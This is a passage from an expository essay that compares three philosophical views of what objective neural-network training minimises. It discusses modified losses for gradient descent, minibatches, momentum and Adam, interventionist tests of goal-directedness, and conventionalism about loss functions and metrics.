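whose error over the step is also of order η³. In the running example, it takes y from 1 to 0.604 in the first step of size 0.1, which is closer to the true 0.600 than the modified loss gets. The linear function ∇L(θₖ)·θ does better still, since its flow lands exactly on the next point.

One has to rebuild both of these functions at every step. Rosca and Deisenroth observe that the usual derivation assumes a single flow that holds at every iteration, and view one depends on the same assumption. The modified loss has a claim to be the objective because it is one fixed function that fits a whole run fairly well, although trivial functions can fit any single step better.

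### Minibatches

In *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), Smith, Dherin and colleagues extend the analysis to training on small batches of examples. Suppose the data form m batches whose losses L₁ to Lₘ average to L, and the program uses each batch once per pass.

To first order in η, a full pass moves the parameters as far as one step of size mη on L would. At second order, the sequence of updates matters. The program evaluates the gradient of batch j after earlier batches have already moved the parameters, and each earlier batch k contributes a term η²Hⱼ∇Lₖ, where Hⱼ is the Hessian of Lⱼ. Smith and colleagues average over all possible orders of the batches. Batch k comes before batch j in half of these orders, so the average is η²/2 times the sum of Hⱼ∇Lₖ over all pairs of different batches. Gradient flow on L for the same length of time would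 give the same sum with the pairs j = k included. Removing those pairs requires a correction of −(η²/2)ΣHⱼ∇Lⱼ, and the loss whose flow includes it is

L + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ‖².

This explains why the penalty applies to each batch's own gradient. In a continuous flow, a batch's gradient would change as the parameters moved along it, but a finite step holds it fixed. The effects of different batches on one another match the flow once averaged, so only each batch's effect on itself needs correcting.

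The penalty can also be written as (η/4)‖∇L‖² plus η/4 times the variance of the batch gradients around their mean. This variance need not vanish at a minimum of L, so L and the modified loss can predict different endpoints for training, unless the model fits every example perfectly. In a one-parameter example with two batches, whose losses are 3(θ − 1)²/2 and (θ + 1)²/2, the average loss has its minimum at θ = 0.5. With step size 0.1 and a random order in each pass, the parameter's average value at the end of a pass settles at 0.541. The modified loss has its minimum at 0.533, which is much closer to that value than 0.5 is.

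The result describes an average over batch orders, and a particular run can differ from that average. It also requires mη to be small, although one pass through a large dataset can take thousands of steps. Smith and colleagues call this assumption "an extreme approximation". Rosca and Deisenroth derive a modified loss for the exact sequence of batches in a run, but it depends on where the parameters were when the sequence began. So the fixed function describes the average run, while the function that better describes an actual run keeps changing.

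A recent application to graph networks, which make predictions about each node of a network from its neighbors, shows how far the proposed function can differ from the one designers intended. Large graphs do not fit in memory, so programs train on sampled pieces, and sampling removes some of the connections. *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* gives the objective of this training as the average loss on the sampled pieces, plus η/4 times the squared gradient of that average, plus η/4 times the variance of the gradients between pieces. The first term differs from the loss on the full graph however small the steps are.

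The team tested the variance term on a large benchmark graph of products. With plain minibatch descent, updating after every piece gave a test accuracy of 77.7%. Summing the gradients of all the pieces before each update, which removes the variance term, gave 70.9%, and training on the full graph gave 72.0%. With Adam, a popular update rule described below, the same first two methods gave 83.2% and 83.0%, so removing the variance term made almost no difference. Accuracy is an indirect test, because it does not measure how closely the steps follow the flow of the proposed function.

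### Momentum and Adam

Momentum adds to each step a fraction β of the previous one. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, summarize earlier results for this rule. After a short initial period, the path stays close to gradient flow, sped up by a factor of 1/(1 − β), on

L + η(1 + β)/(4(1 − β)²) × ‖∇L‖².

At the common setting β = 0.9, the coefficient of ‖∇L‖² is 47.5η, compared with 0.25η for plain gradient descent.

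Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent*, show where most of this comes from. Momentum has a special set of combinations of position and velocity, which a run never leaves once it is there and which other runs approach exponentially fast. They prove that on this set, if the step size is small enough, momentum is exactly plain gradient descent on a modified loss with steps of size η/(1 − β). That loss begins

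L + ηβ/(2(1 − β)²) × ‖∇L‖².

At β = 0.9 the coefficient is 45η. The remaining 2.5η is the ordinary correction for taking plain steps of size 10η.

The function that best predicts the path thus depends on whether we compare steps or flows, as it did for plain gradient descent. With momentum, though, L is not the best predictor for either plain steps or flows. Steps on L reproduce the exact path only if the update rule includes momentum. Momentum therefore supports view one better than plain gradient descent does, although Cattaneo and Shigida also find that at higher orders the continuous equation is in general no longer the gradient flow of any function.

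Adam is harder for the view. It keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. The numbers β and ρ, both below 1, set how long the two averages remember. Cattaneo and colleagues consider training on all the data at once, at a stage when the gradients are large compared with the small constant that prevents division by zero. Parameter j then approximately follows

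dθⱼ/dt = −(1/|∂ⱼL|) × ∂ⱼ(L + c‖∇L‖₁), where c = (η/2)[(1 + β)/(1 − β) − (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)].

Here ∂ⱼ is the partial derivative with respect to θⱼ, and ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the partial derivatives. Users normally set ρ higher than β, which makes c negative. The modified loss then favors steep regions, whereas for gradient descent it favors flat ones.

With β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.999, c is −990η, or about −1 at a step size of 0.001, which is hard to regard as a small correction. Cattaneo and colleagues checked the approximation with ρ = 0.95, for which c is only −10η, and found that a network with about 100,000 parameters stayed close to the predicted path through 100 passes over 10,000 images of digits. In larger image classifiers, raising ρ made the gradients larger, as the formula suggests.

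The factor 1/|∂ⱼL| causes a deeper difficulty. Because of it, Adam follows steepest descent on the modified loss under a metric that stretches each direction by |∂ⱼL|, and so changes from point to point, rather than under the Euclidean metric. View one starts with a fixed metric, so extending it to Adam requires letting the metric vary. Different functions, each paired with a different metric, can then once again produce the same path.

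### When the nominal loss is flat

In the running example, the modified loss only improves on a prediction that was already fairly good. Its advantage is much greater where L does not distinguish among the possible outcomes.

In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) use a version for random batches, which is L plus η/4 times the expected squared length of the batch gradient. They call this sum the entropic loss, by analogy with physical systems at a finite temperature, and say that identifying the added term reveals "what the system is implicitly optimizing". In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) use the entropic loss to predict which of many equally good solutions training will reach.

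In one experiment, a two-layer linear network learns to reproduce its input from labels that contain random noise. In one dimension, the network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and every point on the curve ab = 1 minimizes the expected loss. Gradient flow on the expected loss would stop wherever it met this curve. Training with one random example per step reached the curve quickly, then drifted along it until a and b were both close to 1 or both close to −1. The expected squared gradient on the curve is 4(a² + 1/a²), which is smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

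With 16 inputs, the theory predicts in more detail how the first layer stretches each direction. Suppose the noise has variance λ in some direction and the first layer stretches that direction by a factor s. The second layer must then shrink it by the same factor, and the entropic term depends on s through s² + λ/s², which is smallest when s is the fourth root of λ. The trained networks followed this fourth-root law closely. Adding weight decay, an explicit penalty on large weights, moved the factors toward 1 by about the predicted amounts.

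Arditi and colleagues also predicted the effect of replacing each weight matrix with a product of two matrices. The network can still compute the same functions, but the entropic term is now minimized when all the weights are zero, and in the experiments the products did collapse toward zero. We think these results are the best evidence for view one, because the entropic loss correctly predicted where training would end, while the expected loss did not distinguish between the solutions.

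A defender of the nominal loss can still reply that the program differentiates the loss on one example at a time, never the expected loss. In the one-dimensional case, each step multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − 4η²r²u², where u is the input and r is the error on that example. Barrett and Dherin's two-parameter model shows the same effect, with a different constant because the loss here has no factor of one half. In their model, the shrinking stops because the error goes to zero at the minimum. Here, noise keeps the error from vanishing, so a² − b² keeps shrinking until a² equals b². The code's loss and update rule are therefore enough to explain the drift, and the entropic loss summarizes their combined effect. This summary is very useful with 16 inputs, where following individual steps would be laborious.

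The predictions are also not always accurate. The trained weights departed from them when the inputs varied unequally along directions not aligned with those of the noise. Arditi and colleagues write that they do not yet understand when minimizing the entropic loss predicts the solutions that training favors.

### Inferring the function from the path

If the objective is the function that best predicts the path, we should be able to infer it from the path. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) attempt this in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*. They choose a family of possible penalties, such as multiples of the squared length of the weights, and find the one whose gradient best accounts for the difference between the actual updates and those expected from the loss alone. They call the resulting objective "hypothetical" because the program trains on the loss alone.

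When applied to gradient descent, with the exact flow of L as the baseline, the method recovered the coefficient η/4 from the path. It can also show that a proposed function is inadequate, which counts in favor of view one. In the digit classifiers that Rudoler and colleagues trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, the best penalty on squared weights accounted for only a small part of the remaining gradient, even though dropout is often said to act like such a penalty.

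Another experiment by Rudoler and colleagues exposes a weakness in this view, which is that different objectives can have their minimum at the same final weights. They stopped gradient descent early on a linear regression with ten coefficients. An earlier theorem shows that the stopped weights exactly minimize the loss plus a certain quadratic penalty. The penalty's matrix has 55 free numbers, but the final weights of one run give only ten equations. The researchers fitted a simpler matrix with ten free numbers, and although it differed from the theoretical one, the loss plus this simpler penalty had its minimum at exactly the same weights. To recover the full matrix, they had to combine the final weights from ten different datasets.

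## View two: the objective is the function training would follow under changed conditions

Rudoler and colleagues needed ten datasets to recover a penalty that a single dataset had left ambiguous. Under view two, such changes define the objective as well as helping researchers find it. A trajectory records what the parameters did, but a claim about an objective also covers what they would have done from another starting point, with other data, at a different step size, or with an edited loss. The objective is the function that correctly predicts what the parameters would do in all these cases without being refitted.

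An example from biology, which Okasha (2022) takes from the philosopher Larry Wright in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, shows why a record of behavior is not enough. Freshwater plankton change depth during the day. Light and oxygen normally vary together, so these movements fit two different goals, keeping the light constant and keeping the oxygen constant. An experimenter can use a lamp to vary the light independently of the oxygen. Wright held that such experiments show the goal to be constant light, although he thought the plankton benefited from a steady supply of oxygen. (Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be something like avoiding predators.) In the running example, L and x² + y² fall together on every run, and editing L can separate them as the lamp separates light from oxygen.

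### Reaching the same end from many starts

An older philosophical account explains goals through two properties of behavior, plasticity and persistence. *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj, 2023) takes the first from Richard Braithwaite and the second from Ernest Nagel. Behavior is plastic if it leads to the same end from many starting points, and persistent if it corrects its course around obstacles. A hungry rat in a maze shows both, since it finds the food from any entrance and tries another passage when one is blocked.

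Gradient descent in the running example is plastic, since it reaches the origin from every start. A marble in a bowl is plastic too, but nobody thinks it has a goal, so Bedau uses it as a counterexample in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that independent variables govern the behavior. Bedau replies with a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band. Temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity, so on the simplest reading this pendulum meets Nagel's condition, yet it is no more goal-directed than an ordinary one. Kodaj excludes the marble because it gets stuck behind barriers placed inside the bowl, whereas the rat looks for a way around. By that standard, gradient descent is closer to the marble, because it stops at a poor local minimum if it starts in the wrong valley.

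Even where both properties hold, they identify an end state but not the function being minimized. L and x² + y² both have their minimum at the origin, so reaching it from all directions supports both functions equally. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a similar difficulty in 1959. If another event always accompanies the supposed goal, the behavior is plastic and persistent with respect to both. Kodaj answers that one can usually arrange for the goal to occur without the other event. For instance, if a rat always defecates after eating, an experimenter can prevent it from defecating and see whether it still goes to the food.

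### What counts as an intervention

Woodward's *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) gives a general theory of such tests. On his account, a generalization explains something if we can use it to answer a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Coulomb's law explains the electric field around a long charged wire because it also gives the field that would result if someone added charge to the wire or coiled it. A barometer's reading does not explain a storm, since moving the needle would neither start nor prevent one.

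To test whether X affects Y, Woodward requires an intervention that changes Y, if at all, only through X, and that is uncorrelated with Y's other causes. Training experiments can easily break this rule. Halving the step size η while keeping the number of steps k fixed also halves the total time kη, so a different endpoint could come from either change. Doubling the number of steps when halving the step size avoids this problem because it keeps the total time fixed.

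Suppose that the program in the running example also prints x² + y² after every step. This number falls on every run, but a programmer could replace its formula with any other and the parameters would move exactly as before. The same is true of the number that the program prints as its loss, because the update uses only the gradient. Editing the function from which the program derives the gradient, however, can change how the parameters move.

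Stability under some changes proves little. Woodward's example is the generalization that all the coins in his pocket are dimes. It still holds if the weather changes, but it can fail when a new coin is added, because putting a coin in the pocket does not turn it into a dime. Likewise, x² + y² still falls if the run starts from a different point, but this reveals little about whether it governs the motion.

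Dennett (1991) partly supports view two in *Real Patterns*. He counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a complete list. He adds that to find a predictive pattern of the right sort is to find a causal power, which experimenters can test by manipulating variables. For example, the meaning that passers-by find in a "Free Lunch" sign predicts crowd size better than the color of its lettering does.

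However, Dennett doubts that such tests always leave a single winner. He imagines two people betting on the same data. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one that predicts part of what Jones treats as noise. Both make money. The nominal loss L and the modified loss are related in much the same way. When each is used to predict training by gradient flow, the modified loss accounts for part of the error that L leaves. Dennett thinks that two such patterns can be equally real, and that the choice between them can be up to the observer. A defender of view two therefore needs a stricter test than Dennett's to name one function.

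### Causal definitions of agents and goals

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give a stricter test in *Discovering Agents*. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right. Ice makes it slip in the wrong direction a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. An experimenter lowers that probability to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn about the change over repeated trials. If the mouse now goes left, its policy depends on where the cheese is likely to be. The mouse also responds to changes in the ice, but it stops doing so if the experimenter makes its position irrelevant to getting cheese, so position matters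 to the mouse only as a means of getting cheese. The cheese has no further effects for the experimenter to remove, and the mouse still responds to changes in the cheese's location, so the method identifies cheese as what the mouse values for its own sake.

Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They count the training process as an agent, because training in a different environment would produce a different policy. The trained policy usually isn't an agent, because it stops adapting once training ends. A thermostat alone doesn't meet the definition, but a thermostat together with its designers does, because they would have built it differently if the heater cooled the room.

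They also prove that their method recovers the correct decisions and goals, but the proof assumes that agents respond optimally to every intervention, and gradient descent does not. For example, the flow dx/dt = x − x³ descends a loss with minima at −1 and 1, and a run that starts at −0.5 ends at −1. If someone made the loss near 1 far lower without changing it to the left of zero, the optimum would be near 1, but the run would still end at −1. Training responds to the slope at the current parameters, so applying view two to training requires testing predictions about how the parameters move instead of predictions about the best outcome.

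MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. They start from a candidate utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. For each average utility the system could achieve, they find the most random behavior that achieves it and use that behavior as a model of the system. The score measures how much better the best of these models predicts the actual behavior than chance does. For a mouse that heads toward visible cheese 80% of the time, the average log probability is −0.50 under the best model and −0.69 under a coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always heads toward the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. Rescaling the utility function leaves the score unchanged, and the score is always zero for a utility the system cannot affect.

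This score depends on which utility functions one allows. If they can reward any move in any situation, one can write a function that rewards exactly the moves a mouse makes, so any predictable mouse gets the maximum score. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes the definition and concludes that goal-directedness is not an objective measure, because it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this dependence as a strength because the measure makes the interpretation explicit. This seems a fair answer to the charge of vagueness, but whoever does the measuring still chooses the candidate functions.

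*A Matter of Time* (2026) holds that an organism's most basic goal, to remain viable, comes from its own organization, whereas an outside observer usually specifies a machine's goal in advance. The tests above don't capture this distinction, because under view two the objective is whichever function predicts the response to a change, regardless of the goal's origin.

### The test applied to training

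In training, a candidate consists of a function and a rule for how the parameters move given that function, such as Euclidean gradient flow or steps of size η. To test a candidate, we fix both using one run, change one condition, and compare the predicted run with the actual one. The condition can be the starting point, the step size, the data or the formula for the loss.

A change to the data or the formula changes L itself, so no single function of the parameters could describe training both before and after the change. The recipe for the function, such as "the average error on the current examples", must stay fixed instead. In the two-batch example from view one, the losses were 3(θ − 1)²/2 and (θ + 1)²/2. If the second batch is deleted, the recipe for L correctly predicts that θ will go to 1. The recipe for the modified loss also predicts this, but the modified loss calculated before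 the deletion does not, because its minimum is at 0.533.

The next table shows the factor by which y changes in one step of the running example. The step size is 0.1 except in the third row.

| Change | Actual | Steps on L | Steps on (x² + y²)/2, metric diag(1, 1/4) | Flow on L + 0.025‖∇L‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.619 |
| Start at (−2, 3) | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.619 |
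| Step size 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.953 |
| 4y² becomes 9y² | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.271 |

Changing the starting point does not distinguish these candidates, but it eliminates L + (y − x⁴)², which was built to fit a single path. Changing the step size counts against the last column, which uses the modified loss for step size 0.1. At step size 0.01, its error is almost nine times that of the flow on L. Restoring its accuracy requires changing the coefficient from 0.025 to 0.0025, and each new step size requires another coefficient.

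The candidate (x² + y²)/2 fails only when someone edits the loss. A new metric, diag(1, 1/9), would make it fit again, but the test does not allow refitting. L passes in every row because the program computes its steps from L. Under view two, this is why L is the objective, though a defender of view one might call it trivial.

### A family of modified losses

A defender of view one can give a better reply by offering a family of functions, L + (η/4)‖∇L‖², with one member for each step size. The formula never needs refitting, and it predicts the response to all four kinds of change. Physics has a good precedent for this. A body in surroundings at a fixed temperature settles where its free energy is lowest. Free energy depends on the temperature, so the function changes whenever the temperature does, but physicists still say the body minimizes it.

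The family covers a narrower range of step sizes than L does. At step size 0.2, its formula predicts that each step multiplies y by 0.326, but the actual factor is 0.200. At 0.3, each step multiplies y by −0.2, so the parameters jump from one side of the x axis to the other. No flow can match this, because gradient descent also keeps a run on the x axis if it starts there. A flow that did the same could not carry other runs across the axis, since the paths of a flow cannot cross. Woodward requires explanations to hold only under some class of interventions, so the family still explains something, though less than steps on L do.

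The family also takes L as an input, so predicting the effect of an edited loss requires editing L and then recomputing the extra term. In plain gradient descent, the extra term cannot change unless L or the step size does. This gives L priority in explaining how training responds to edits. It does not make the modified loss unreal, any more than depending on temperature makes free energy unreal.

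### Which interventions count

Which functions pass depends on which changes the table includes. Without the last row, (x² + y²)/2 would do as well as L. If the table included a switch from gradient descent to Adam, no function would pass with its rule fixed, because the motion would change while L stayed the same.

Defenders of view two can reply that the program itself suggests the list. The loss, the data, the step size and the start are separate entries, and a programmer can change one without changing the others, as Woodward's conditions require. But a second program could differentiate (x² + y²)/2 and multiply the gradient by the matrix diag(1, 4) before each step. It would produce the same runs as the first program from every start and at every step size, yet the function its programmer can edit is (x² + y²)/2. A third program could multiply x by 1 − η and y by 1 − 4η, with no function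 in it. Oddly, under view two, the first two programs have different objectives and the third may have none, although all three produce the same parameters at every step.

One can accept this result by treating an objective as a fact about how a process produces its motion. Kenton and colleagues' thermostat example suggests how to treat the third program. If its programmer calculated the multipliers from L, and would have calculated different ones from a different loss, then the program and programmer together follow L. But then someone has to decide where the process begins and ends before applying the test.

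### When the code does not follow the stated loss

So far, L has been both the function that the designers state and the one that the code differentiates. These functions can differ, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the designers' statement of the objective. The intervention test can detect the difference.

Decoupled weight decay shrinks the weights directly at each step, whereas ordinary weight decay adds a penalty to the loss. The two are equivalent for plain gradient descent but differ for Adam, which rescales the gradient of the loss but not the decoupled decay. Without its running averages, Adam moves each parameter at a constant speed in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose this speed is 1, the stated loss is (x − a)²/2, and the decay adds −0.5x to the velocity. With small steps, x settles close to 1 when a = 1 and close to 2 when a = 5. Adding the corresponding penalty,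 x²/4, to the loss would instead put the minimum at 0.67 and 3.33. Changing a shows that training minimizes the stated loss with x confined between −2 and 2, although the code does not specify this limit.

Gradient clipping, which caps the length of each gradient, can also change the endpoint. In the two-batch example, suppose the program clips each batch's gradient at length 1. Between θ = 0 and θ = 2/3, the two clipped gradients are equal and opposite, so a pass through both batches leaves θ where it was. Training can therefore stop almost anywhere in this interval, even though the stated average loss has a single minimum at 0.5. This behavior is correctly predicted by a different function, which replaces each batch's squared error with a curve that becomes a straight line wherever the slope would exceed 1.

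Rounding creates a larger discrepancy. Programs sometimes round weights to save memory, but a rounded number doesn't respond to small changes, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. A straight-through estimator computes the gradient as if the rounding had not happened. Let r(x) be x rounded to the nearest whole number, and let the stated loss be (r(x) − 0.3)²/2. This loss is lowest, at 0.045, between −0.5 and 0.5. The update, however, is −η(r(x) − 0.3), which moves x from 0 up to 0.5 and then keeps it hovering there. About 30% of the time, r(x) is 1 and the stated loss is 0.245, so training repeatedly leaves the region where the stated loss is lowest. The function with slope r(x) − 0.3 predicts this motion, and replacing 0.3 with another target predicts how training would respond to that target.

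In other cases, no function passes. A stop-gradient instruction makes a program treat some quantity as a constant when it differentiates. Programmers use it when a system learns from its own predictions, so that the prediction moves toward the target while the target stays put. Suppose that the stated loss is (x − 2y)²/2 and that the code stops the gradient through 2y. The flow is then

dx/dt = −(x − 2y), dy/dt = 0.

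Under Euclidean distance, no function generates this flow, because the cross-derivatives of (x − 2y, 0) are −2 and 0. The flow is steepest descent on the stated loss under the metric with rows (1, −2) and (−2, 5), but that metric gives the wrong prediction when the loss changes. If someone adds y²/2 to the loss, outside the stopped part, steepest descent under the same metric predicts dx/dt = −x, while the actual dx/dt is still −(x − 2y). Every other metric that fits the original flow also fails to predict this. One can say that x follows (x − c)²/2, where c is the current value of 2y, but that function changes whenever y does. With Euclidean distance, view two therefore implies that this process has no objective, even though its original stated loss never rises along the flow.

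## View three: only a class of equivalent losses is real

Under view two, two programs that produce the same parameters at every step can have different objectives, because their programmers can edit different functions. Defenders of view three deny that the runs themselves differ in this way. They hold that when losses produce the same motion, only what those losses have in common is real. Asking which one training really minimizes is like asking whether today's temperature is really in Celsius or in Fahrenheit. People can have good reasons to prefer one scale, but both describe the same temperature.

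The mathematician Poincaré took this attitude to geometry in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902). He held that asking whether Euclidean geometry is true makes no more sense than asking whether the metric system is true and the old weights and measures false. View three applies his position to loss functions by combining it with some elementary facts about gradients.

### Relabeling the contours

Adding a constant to the loss leaves the motion unchanged, and multiplying the loss by a positive constant a changes only the speed. *When Does Learning Renormalize?* (2025) proves that if θ(t) solves the gradient flow on L, then θ(at) solves the flow on aL. Both flows visit the same points in the same order.

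The same is true of any function φ(L) whose derivative φ′ is positive. By the chain rule,

∇φ(L) = φ′(L)∇L.

At every point, the gradients of L and φ(L) have the same direction, and their lengths differ by the factor φ′(L). Replacing L by φ(L) (a monotone transformation) therefore leaves the parameters on the same path but changes how fast they move along it (a time reparameterization).

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, states the result for any positive rescaling of time. If the parameters obey dθ/dt = −∇L/a(t) for a positive function a(t), then by time t they have gone as far along the gradient-flow path as ordinary gradient flow goes in time ∫₀ᵗ du/a(u). They cover the whole path if this integral grows without limit. If 1/a(t) is e^(−t), the integral never exceeds 1, and on the loss x²/2 the parameter approaches about 0.37 of its starting value instead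 of 0. Singh notes that theorems about the path or end point of gradient flow still hold after the rescaling, but theorems about the rate of convergence do not.

Gradient flow on two equivalent losses can follow the same path at very different speeds. On x²/2, the flow gives x = x₀e^(−t), which never reaches zero. On ln(x²/2), the flow is dx/dt = −2/x, so x² falls at the constant rate 4 and reaches zero at time x₀²/4.

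A step-size schedule can undo the change in speed caused by replacing L with φ(L). The gradient of φ(L) is φ′(L) times the gradient of L, so if the program divides the step size by φ′(L) at the current point, every step is identical to a step on L. For ln L, the step size becomes ηL. A defender of view three can therefore treat speed as a property of the schedule and count only the path as evidence about the loss.

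Economists treat preferences in a similar way. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking as well as 100, 5 and 0 do. In training, the contours, which are the surfaces on which the loss is constant, correspond to the ranking. Euclidean gradient flow crosses them at right angles, whatever the value of the loss on each one.

The comparison is imperfect in two ways. An economist can use any increasing function, but for gradient flow φ′ must also be positive. For example, (L − 1)³ increases with L, but its gradient vanishes where L = 1, so a run that starts at L = 2.5 never gets below that contour. Paths also contain less information than a shopper's ranking, which compares any two drinks. If a landscape has two valleys, the contours near the bottom of each are separate, so we can relabel them independently, provided that the labels join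 smoothly at the pass between the valleys. Either valley can then be the deeper one without any change to the paths.

### What shrinks the class

These equivalences concern the total loss and mostly fail if each example's loss is transformed before averaging. Suppose a model outputs its only parameter, θ, as its prediction for every example, and the correct answers are 0, 0 and 3. The average squared error is lowest at the mean, θ = 1, and squaring that average error leaves the minimum there. Squaring each example's loss first gives the sum 2θ⁴ + (3 − θ)⁴, whose minimum satisfies 2θ³ = (3 − θ)³, so θ is about 1.33. Taking the square root of each loss instead gives the absolute errors, whose sum is lowest at the median, θ = 0.

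Applying φ to each example's loss ℓᵢ before summing gives a total whose gradient is the sum of φ′(ℓᵢ)∇ℓᵢ. Squaring therefore gives more weight to examples with large losses, and taking the square root gives them less. For training to follow the same path on every dataset, φ′ must generally be the same for all examples, so φ can only multiply losses by a positive constant and add constants. Economists face the same restriction when they average utilities over uncertain outcomes. A model that can fit every example exactly is a partial exception, because squaring each example's loss leaves its perfect solutions unchanged, though training may reach a different one.

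Random batches make the class depend on the batch size. If the program squares the average loss of each batch, then with small steps θ settles near the minimum of the average of these squares. In the same example, that minimum is at about 1.33 for batches of one, about 1.17 for batches of two, and back at 1 when each batch contains all three examples. So two losses that are equivalent for training on the full dataset may not be equivalent for training on batches. The schedule that restores the clock is also harder to apply, because it requires the loss on all the data, which a program that processes one batch at a time does not have.

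Steps of fixed size break the equivalence even without noise. In the running example, one step of size 0.1 on L takes the parameters from (1, 1) to (0.9, 0.6). A step of the same size on L² takes them to (0.5, −1), across the x axis, which gradient flow never crosses. On ln(x²/2), successive steps of that size take x from 1 to 0.8, 0.55, 0.19 and then −0.89. x can never settle, because the steps grow as it approaches zero.

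Even a constant factor in the loss matters for gradient descent. In the running example, training on L converges at step size 0.3, but training on 2L diverges, because doubling the loss has the same effect as doubling the step size to 0.6, above the limit of 0.5. Multiplying the loss by a and dividing the step size by a leaves every step unchanged, with or without random batches. The modified loss from view one is consistent with this, since the substitution turns L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² into a times itself. For plain gradient descent, the safest version of view three therefore concerns the loss and the step size together.

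### Update rules that ignore the scale

With some update rules, multiplying the loss by a positive constant leaves the updates unchanged, even at the same step size. Sign descent uses only the sign of each partial derivative and moves every parameter by the same amount. Muon, an update rule for weight matrices, averages recent gradients into a matrix and sets all its nonzero singular values (the amounts by which the matrix stretches space along its main directions) to 1. Singh notes that the singular values of a gradient descent update are instead proportional to the gradient's. A constant factor also cancels in Adam's ratio of running averages, apart from the effect of the small constant that prevents division by zero.

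A factor that varies during the run cancels under fewer conditions than a constant one. It cancels in sign descent and Muon without momentum, because φ′(L) multiplies the whole current gradient by one positive number. With momentum, both methods combine gradients from several steps, at which φ′(L) had different values, so the factor no longer cancels. It doesn't cancel in Adam either, because Adam also averages over steps. The table covers full-batch training, and sign descent without momentum.

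| Replacement for L | Gradient flow | Gradient descent, fixed step | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L + 7 | Same motion | Same steps | Same steps |
| 2L | Same path, twice as fast | Same as doubling the step size | Same steps |
| L² | Same path, different clock | Different path | Same steps |
| Each example's loss squared | Generally a different path | Generally a different path | Generally a different path |

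Singh's experiments suggest that changing the clock matters much less than rescaling each parameter separately. Adam rescales each parameter by its own number, whereas scalar-Adam rescales the whole gradient by a single number. Singh compared both with gradient descent on hyperspectral scenes, which are images recorded at many wavelengths, using a model that multiplies two matrices. On the two main scenes, scalar-Adam and gradient descent agreed in all sixteen pairs of runs, while Adam differed substantially. Smaller steps did not close Adam's gap. On all four scenes, the distance between Adam's solution and gradient descent's remained hundreds to thousands of times the distance between two gradient descent runs with different step sizes. Singh's theorem about clocks does not strictly cover scalar-Adam, whose single number comes from a running average, so these results support view three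 beyond the cases the theorem covers.

### Geometry as a convention

A stronger version of view three treats the metric as a convention too. On this version, L with Euclidean distance and (x² + y²)/2 with the metric diag(1, 1/4) are two descriptions of one flow, and only the flow is real. Surace and colleagues come close to this position in discussing the brain. They write that if nothing constrains the metric, the choice between a gradient model and an equation with no cost function "may be a matter of subjective preferences".

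Poincaré's argument about geometry has the same structure. He imagines a world inside a sphere of radius R, where the temperature at distance r from the center is proportional to R² − r² and every object has a length proportional to its temperature. Travelers heading outward shrink, and so do their steps, so they never reach the boundary and believe their world is infinite. Their rulers shrink too, so their measurements fit a non-Euclidean geometry. An outsider would describe the same world as a Euclidean ball with unusual physics.

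Real astronomers could face the same choice. Poincaré asked what would follow if measurements of a star's parallax, its apparent shift as the Earth moves, conflicted with Euclidean geometry. Astronomers could give up Euclidean geometry, or keep it and conclude that light does not travel in straight lines. He expected everyone to prefer the second.

Reichenbach (1958), in *The Philosophy of Space & Time*, describes what such a hidden influence would have to be like. He imagines people living on a flat plane beneath a glass surface with a hump in it. A force changes the length of every ruler on the plane to match the shadow of a ruler on the glass above, so the people measure a hump even though their plane is flat. If the force were heat, they could detect it, because copper and wood expand by different amounts. Reichenbach therefore supposes a universal force, which affects all materials alike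 and which no wall can block. Measurement cannot reveal it until someone defines what it means for two distant lengths to be equal.

*The Conventionality of Geometry Is Merely Incomplete* (Roberts, 2025) quotes Einstein's 1921 claim that experiments test only the sum of geometry and physical laws. In training, the metric corresponds to the geometry and the function's downhill pull corresponds to the forces, and we can likewise use the parameters' motion to test only the combination of function and metric. Some questions can still have factual answers once a convention is chosen. According to *Spacetime Conventionalism Revisited* (2023), Reichenbach thought that gravity affects all measuring instruments alike and so defines a single geometry. That geometry follows once people agree to set universal forces to zero. Likewise, once people agree to use Euclidean distance, the flow determines the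 loss up to a constant.

### How much freedom the parallel gives

Reichenbach went further and claimed that any geometry could replace any other, given a suitable universal force. Mulder (2026), in *Conventionalism in general relativity?*, distinguishes this from the weaker claim that every geometry has at least one workable alternative. Only the analogue of the weaker claim holds for training. The flow always has alternative descriptions, but a function can serve as the loss only if it decreases along the flow.

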